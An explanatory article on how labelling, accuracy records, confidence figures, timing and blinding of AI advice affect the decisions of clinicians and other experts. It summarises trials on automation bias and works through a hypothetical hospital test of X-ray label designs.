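The effect of an AI label may depend on whether the text sounds like it was written by a machine or a person. Readers may doubt a label that doesn't match the style, or judge the same wording differently once they think they know who wrote it.

Correctly labelled advice can't separate the two influences, since every AI label comes with AI writing. Adding deliberately wrong labels, as the financial advice experiment *Trustworthy FinAInce* did, makes it possible to compare all four combinations. In this invented example, readers accept the following shares of equally good advice:

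| | Human label | AI label | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 75% | 65% | −10 points |
| Written by an AI | 70% | 72% | +2 points |

The interaction between label and style is the difference between the two effects, which is 12 points. If researchers used only correct labels, they would compare 75% with 72% and find a small preference for human advice. They would miss that readers strongly penalise human writing labelled as AI but slightly favour AI writing with the same label. The group that sees no labels shows how readers respond to each style when they have to guess the source.

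Existing experiments tend to cover only part of such a table. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, human experts wrote all the findings. Lin and Zhang used GPT-4 to adapt all their posts, labelled or not. If the label's effect depends on the style of the text, results from these two kinds of text could differ even among the same readers. Style is less likely to matter for the Greek teachers or the participants in the slider experiments, who received advice in the form of a mark or a position on a scale.

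## Deciding how to present AI advice to experts

The wording of a source label is usually not the most important thing a hospital or school can change about an AI tool. In the X-ray experiments by Gaube and colleagues, the AI label made no significant difference to accuracy in 2021 and added 3 to 4 percentage points in the simple comparisons from 2023. Wrong advice has had much larger effects on accuracy than the label has.

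### What wrong advice costs

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All of the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them how language models work and how to judge their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had the original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

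Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The suggested diagnosis was ALS, and the evidence cited for it included an electromyogram that wasn't in the case.

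Physicians with the original suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so if both groups did equally well on the other cases, the raw gap of 11.6 points implies a loss of about 23 points on each affected case. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a wrong suggestion was probably even larger. No group worked unaided, so part of the gap must exist because correct suggestions helped. Bihorac points out that the trial also can't show how much the course helped, since everyone took it.

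In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Compared with that baseline, a standard model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, lowered it by 11.3 percentage points.

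These two figures suggest that clinicians would do better without a tool if more than roughly one in five of its predictions were as bad as the biased ones. If b is the share of such predictions, the average effect would be 2.9·(1 − b) − 11.3·b, which is zero when b is 0.20.

Comparing the losses from wrong advice directly with label effects would be slightly unfair, because a label appears on every case and wrong advice on only some. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists were 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice. At that rate, cutting a tool's errors from 10 per 100 suggestions to 5 would raise overall accuracy by 2 points. A label that raised accuracy by 3 points when advice was right and lowered it by 8 when advice was wrong would produce about the same overall gain if 90% of the advice were right (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.9).

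Reducing an AI tool's errors should help no matter how experts react to the label, whereas the label could make their decisions less accurate. A designer should therefore start by reducing the tool's errors, especially the most harmful ones, and then help experts catch the rest. The label is the third priority, but its wording is so easy to change that it's still worth testing.

### A deployed label has to be true

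A hospital treating real patients can't attribute a machine's advice to "Dr. Johnson" and explain the deception afterwards, as researchers can. If an experiment found that physicians made better decisions when they thought AI advice came from a colleague, the hospital would have to find an honest way to get the same benefit.

The most relevant duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that marks students' work and AI in medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. Article 13 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy and known limitations in its instructions. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

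Article 50 covers systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots. Providers must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. None of these articles specifically mentions putting a human name on an AI's X-ray report, but it's hard to see how radiologists could oversee an AI properly if they thought they were reading a colleague's opinion.

Under the Act, Article 50 and the high-risk rules for uses such as marking were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the two high-risk dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a buyer should check which date applies to a product. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also forbids claims that could mislead users about a device's performance.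 An outdated accuracy figure could be a problem under that rule even if the advice is correctly labelled as AI.

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that US Food and Drug Administration guidance calls on developers to make an AI's logic clear enough for clinicians to review. Jabbour and colleagues tested one common way of doing this by showing half of their clinicians a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For a model biased by age, the heatmap could highlight low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps still lost 9.1 points of accuracy when the predictions were biased. This was 2.3 points better than without heatmaps, a difference well within the range of chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Enabling clinicians to review an AI's reasoning therefore does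 not necessarily make them much better at finding its errors.

### A plain "AI" label or a measured record

A plain "AI" label leaves experts to guess how good the system is, because a tool that is wrong once in four cases would get the same label as one that is wrong once in fifty. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues with an invented disease, physicians weren't told whether anyone had validated the AI. The researchers think the physicians probably assumed it was validated and free of errors. Other experts might assume the opposite, and the designer wouldn't know which assumption they had made.

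There is little evidence that showing experts a tool's measured accuracy improves their decisions. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which performance figures increased clinicians' trust, but more trust helps only if the tool is reliable. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, gave 420 American primary care physicians either more or less information about a fictional tool called MedAssist. The extra information didn't significantly change their confidence, their opinion of the tool or their stated decisions. The cases had no right answers, so the survey couldn't show whether the information made physicians' decisions more accurate.

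A published accuracy record can also become outdated. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, told 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students that an AI for classifying heart sounds had been 96% accurate in validation. The participants classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal in four blocks, while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero.

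Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, but their average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. The researchers suspect that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. That is plausible, but everyone saw the figure, so testing it would require a group that didn't.

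The 96% was also less informative than it looks. The researchers gave the AI's sensitivity as 97% and its specificity as 89%. Those figures can average 96% only if most of the validation recordings were abnormal, roughly seven in eight. Suppose that a clinic uses the same AI on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have abnormal heart sounds:

| | AI reports "abnormal" | AI reports "normal" |
|---|---|---|
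| 100 patients with abnormal sounds | 97 | 3 |
| 900 patients with normal sounds | 99 | 801 |

The AI would be right about only half of the patients it called abnormal (97 of 196) but more than 99% of those it called normal. The Danish physicians who received accuracy percentages for an AI prediction gave positive and negative results equal weight, although the evidence didn't justify this. It may therefore be better to do the calculation for them. A label could read "AI result: abnormal. In our clinic, about half of these results are correct (audit of March 2026)". The date would show readers how old the evidence was, and the clinic would have to repeat the audit to keep the label accurate.

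### Confidence for each case

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every suggestion, so it can't help an expert work out which ones are wrong. A confidence figure for each case can help if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the suggestions given with 80% confidence turn out to be right.

In a hypothetical example, a tool gives 70% of its suggestions with high confidence and is right in 95% of those cases. It gives the other 30% with low confidence and is right in 60% of them. An expert who always followed the tool would be right 84.5% of the time. An expert who followed only the high-confidence suggestions and decided the other cases alone, with 75% accuracy, would be right 89% of the time. This gain depends on the expert doing better than the tool on the low-confidence cases. If those cases are so difficult that the expert is also right only 60% of the time, there is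 no gain.

Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested this with clinicians. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved performance overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain, perhaps because they stopped checking its advice. In the other, explanations helped experts but not nonexperts when the AI was uncertain. Because high confidence figures may mislead clinicians, designers should check how often the AI's most confident suggestions are wrong before displaying the figures.

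A system can also use confidence to decide whether to show advice. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, uncertain AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal from Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran that experiment. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, clinicians would read the rest, and clinicians would see AI assistance only when they were unsure. This would remove the uncertain suggestions that do most harm. But no clinician would check the AI's confident errors, so the proposal requires much stronger evidence about those errors than a label does.

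### Advice before or after the expert's own judgement

Many people think experts should make their own assessment before they see AI advice. In a recent review cited by Bihorac, W. Michael Brode recommends this to physicians and asks developers to build it into their software. The aim is to avoid the anchoring that Gaube and colleagues suspected in their 2021 experiment.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they wrote their own answers. They gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other wrote their own answers using conventional resources, pasted these into the AI with the case, and then revised them. The AI compared its own analysis with the physician's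 and commented on the differences.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing AI advice | 75% |
| AI after the physician's own answer | 82% |
| AI before the physician's own answer | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median rather than the average. The two orders differed by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the trial doesn't show that either is better overall. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps (p = 0.026). They also finished each case about a minute sooner, but that difference wasn't significant.

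These results mostly show what happens with good advice. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, and an AI that scores 87% when physicians score 75% will usually help those who follow it closely. Still, when physicians answered alone and then consulted the AI, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%.

Schlicker and colleagues tested when to show advice from a failing AI, a case where an independent first judgement should be most useful. Half of the participants classified each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer, which didn't improve their final accuracy overall. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, 52% of their final answers were right, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers hadn't become less accurate, so they were abandoning correct ones. Their confidence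 in their first answers had fallen over the four blocks, which may be why they deferred to the AI. The last block also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so its results may not apply to ordinary errors.

Asking experts for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice is still useful, because it shows which answers the advice changed and may help experts keep their diagnostic skills. But current evidence doesn't show that it reliably protects against wrong advice.

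Showing the AI a physician's diagnoses can also make its advice less independent. In a sample of 58 cases from the workflow trial, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases where it had seen the physician's list, but in only 3% of matched cases where it hadn't. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. A physician who took the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would have been counting their own opinion twice. Running the AI on the case alone and saving its answer before showing it the physician's list would avoid this problem.

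### Review without knowing the source

An organisation can also withhold the source of individual suggestions without lying. It can tell staff and patients that an AI does some of the preliminary work, but not tell the expert reviewing a case whether the suggestion came from the AI or a person.

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) used this arrangement with heart ultrasound. For each of 3,495 scans, either an AI or a sonographer (a technician trained in ultrasound) first measured the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Ten cardiologists then reviewed the measurements and corrected them if necessary.

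The cardiologists changed the AI's measurement by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of scans and the sonographer's in 27.2%, a difference of 10.4 points (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 13.2). They might simply have found the AI's measurements more persuasive, so the researchers also compared their final figures with those other cardiologists had reported when the patients were first scanned. The average difference was 6.29 points with the AI and 7.23 with the sonographer, which suggests that the AI's measurements were more consistent with cardiologists' judgement. Reviews took a median of 54 seconds with the AI and 64 with the sonographer.

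The blinding worked well. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32% of scans, guessed wrongly for 24% and were unsure about the rest. But their final figures were much closer to the first measurement (2.79 points away when it came from the AI and 3.77 when it came from the sonographer) than to the earlier cardiologist's. He and colleagues take this as a sign of anchoring. Removing the label therefore removes prejudice about the source, but experts are still influenced by a number they have already seen.

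The trial can't show whether an AI label would have changed the cardiologists' decisions, because none of them saw one. A hospital could find out by adding two groups in which cardiologists are told the true source of the measurements, then comparing how often they correct the AI's measurements with and without the label. If they correct labelled measurements more often, the hospital can check whether the extra corrections bring the measurements closer to an independent reading.

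Source-blind review has drawbacks, however. The AI could have traced the heart in every beat, but He and colleagues showed only one beat so that its work would look like a sonographer's. Reviewers also can't watch for mistakes typical of an AI if they don't know which cases it measured. The method needs a mixture of human and AI work, so it would be pointless in a department where an AI does all the first readings. It's unclear whether continuous blinding would satisfy the AI Act, under which people overseeing a system should understand its limits. Blinding seems more suitable for periodic audits than for daily use, with the true source kept in the record.

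### A procedure for a local test

A hospital can run a small experiment on old cases to test which presentation works best with its own tool and staff, since this cannot be determined from these studies. No patient's treatment would depend on the answers.

1. Choose cases where later tests or an expert panel have established the right answer. Include cases with right advice and cases with both kinds of wrong advice, missed problems and false alarms. A school would use marks that are too harsh and too lenient. Real mistakes by the tool are best, because invented ones may be easier or harder to notice.
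2. Write two or three presentations that are all true, such as a plain "AI" label and one with the tool's measured record. Tell participants that the record describes normal use and that the test contains a different mixture of cases.
3. Randomly assign presentations to cases for each expert, so that each case appears under every presentation but nobody sees the same case twice. If experts would carry over information from one presentation to the next, give each person only one.
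4. Record the final answer and the time taken. Ask some experts to judge some cases without advice, to find out whether the tool helps at all.
5. Calculate accuracy with right advice (a_c) and with wrong advice (a_w) for each presentation, separately for each kind of error.
6. Combine these figures using the tool's real error rates, rather than the share of errors in the test, and weight each mistake by its cost.

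Experts will probably be more suspicious in a test with many errors than they are at work, but the comparison between presentations is still fair if the extra suspicion affects every presentation equally.

### A worked example

Suppose that a hospital uses an AI to look for collapsed lungs on emergency X-rays. An audit of 1,000 X-rays finds that 920 of its results are right, 20 miss a collapsed lung and 60 are false alarms. The hospital tests a plain "AI" label against one that also states how often that type of result is correct. The test gives these invented results:

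| AI result | Number per 1,000 X-rays | Radiologists right, plain label | Radiologists right, label with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, correct | 80 | 97% | 95% |
| No collapsed lung, correct | 840 | 98% | 97% |
| No collapsed lung, wrong | 20 | 40% | 60% |
| Collapsed lung, wrong | 60 | 60% | 75% |

Adding the record makes radiologists defer less. Weighted by the numbers in the audit, their accuracy falls from 97.9% to 96.8% when the advice is right and rises from 55.0% to 71.3% when it is wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changes, from 94.5% to 94.8%, because right advice is much more common than wrong advice. The tool is right 92% of the time, and if that figure were above about 94%, adding the record would lower overall accuracy.

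The costs make a bigger difference. Assume that the hospital considers a missed collapsed lung as bad as ten unnecessary follow-up scans:

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Plain label | Label with record |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs missed | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| Unnecessary follow-up scans | 40.8 | 40.2 |
| Total cost, in follow-up scans | 184.8 | 160.2 |

The label with a record saves the equivalent of about 25 follow-up scans, nearly all of it from finding 2.4 more collapsed lungs.

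To plan the test, the hospital needs to know how many decisions on wrong advice will give a usable estimate. If accuracy with wrong advice is about p under both labels, and the hospital wants to know the difference to within E either way with 95% confidence, the number of decisions per label is approximately

n = 2·p·(1 − p)·(1.96 / E)²

With p = 0.5 and E = 0.10, n is 192. Accepting a margin of 15 points would reduce n to 85. The hospital needs this number separately for misses and for false alarms, because a label may affect the two differently.

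Twenty radiologists could provide 200 decisions per label for each type of error if each judged ten misses and ten false alarms under each label. With two labels, each radiologist would see 40 X-rays with wrong advice. Keeping the AI's error rate at the real 8% would require 500 X-rays per person, which is unrealistic. Adding only 120 X-rays with correct advice would bring the total to a more manageable 160, perhaps over four sessions, but the advice would then be wrong in one case out of four.

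If 30 of those 120 correct results were collapsed lungs, the test would show fairly clearly that the record helps radiologists catch misses, because the improvement of 20 points would have a margin of error of about 10. But the saving of 25 follow-up scans would have a margin of about 34, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 10 to a saving of 59. Much of this uncertainty comes from cases where the advice is right, because even a small loss of accuracy there affects many patients. These margins also assume that every answer is independent, and would be wider if some radiologists or X-rays responded unusually to the label.

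Doubling the number of radiologists would reduce the margin to about 24 scans. If the hospital can't recruit them, it could reasonably choose the label with the record, since the estimate favours it and the change is cheap, but it shouldn't describe the benefit as established. Published trials face the same difficulty. The 2025 version of the workflow trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, was designed with 225 cases to give it a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two orders. The observed difference was only 3 points, and detecting one of that size would take about 11 times as many cases, or roughly 2,500.

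### When tools improve and experts gain experience

One objection to this testing is that the results will soon be out of date. The language-model trials used GPT-4 models, which newer systems have since surpassed, and experts who work with AI every day may stop noticing the label or learn exactly when to trust the advice.

The first part of the objection is right. In the worked example, a better tool can reverse the choice of label even if radiologists behave exactly as before. Suppose that an update halves both kinds of error, so that the tool makes 10 misses and 30 false alarms per 1,000 X-rays. The plain label now leads to 38 mistakes, equivalent to 116 follow-up scans, and the label with a record leads to 42, equivalent to 119. The label with a record has therefore lost its earlier advantage, and the tool's accuracy of 96% is now above the break-even point. In practice, the record on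 the label would also improve, and radiologists would probably become less sceptical. The hospital can redo the calculation as soon as it has new error rates, but it has to repeat the test to find out whether radiologists' behaviour has changed.

Medical Economics reports a stronger version of this concern from an August 2026 essay in JAMA. According to the essay, experts are especially inclined to distrust and override algorithms, even when they know the algorithm is more accurate, and they may also lose their own skills as they rely more on AI. If both happen, human corrections will do more harm as tools improve. A hospital could then have to choose between finding a way to present advice that discourages needless overrides and letting the AI decide some cases alone. Experts who had lost skill would also find it harder to notice the AI's remaining errors, so their accuracy when the advice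 is right would, on its own, be a poor guide to that decision.

The evidence that experience alone will correct label effects is weak. Only one of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed followed clinicians' use of AI over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance. In that one study, clinicians followed clinical guidelines more closely throughout two weeks of AI support, but this doesn't show that they became better at spotting wrong advice. Participants in the heart-sound experiment barely noticed an AI's decline over 40 cases, and physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues still believed a meaningless classification after seeing 60 patients' outcomes.

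Vinas suggests in Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) that training in critical thinking could help, because it has reduced similar mistakes about cause and effect. But training in AI didn't prevent the large losses in accuracy in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Direct feedback may work better, such as telling radiologists each month which wrong suggestions they accepted and which right ones they rejected.

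AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should monitor a system's accuracy themselves, since they can see patterns across thousands of cases that an individual physician can't.

The hospital in the example could combine this monitoring with a continuing label test. If each of its 20 radiologists read ten old X-rays a month, two of them with wrong advice, it would collect 480 decisions on wrong advice in a year. A change in a_c or a_w would show that radiologists were responding differently. The hospital would have reason to run the full test again if it got a new version of the tool, if its patient group changed, or if radiologists began overriding the AI much more or less often.
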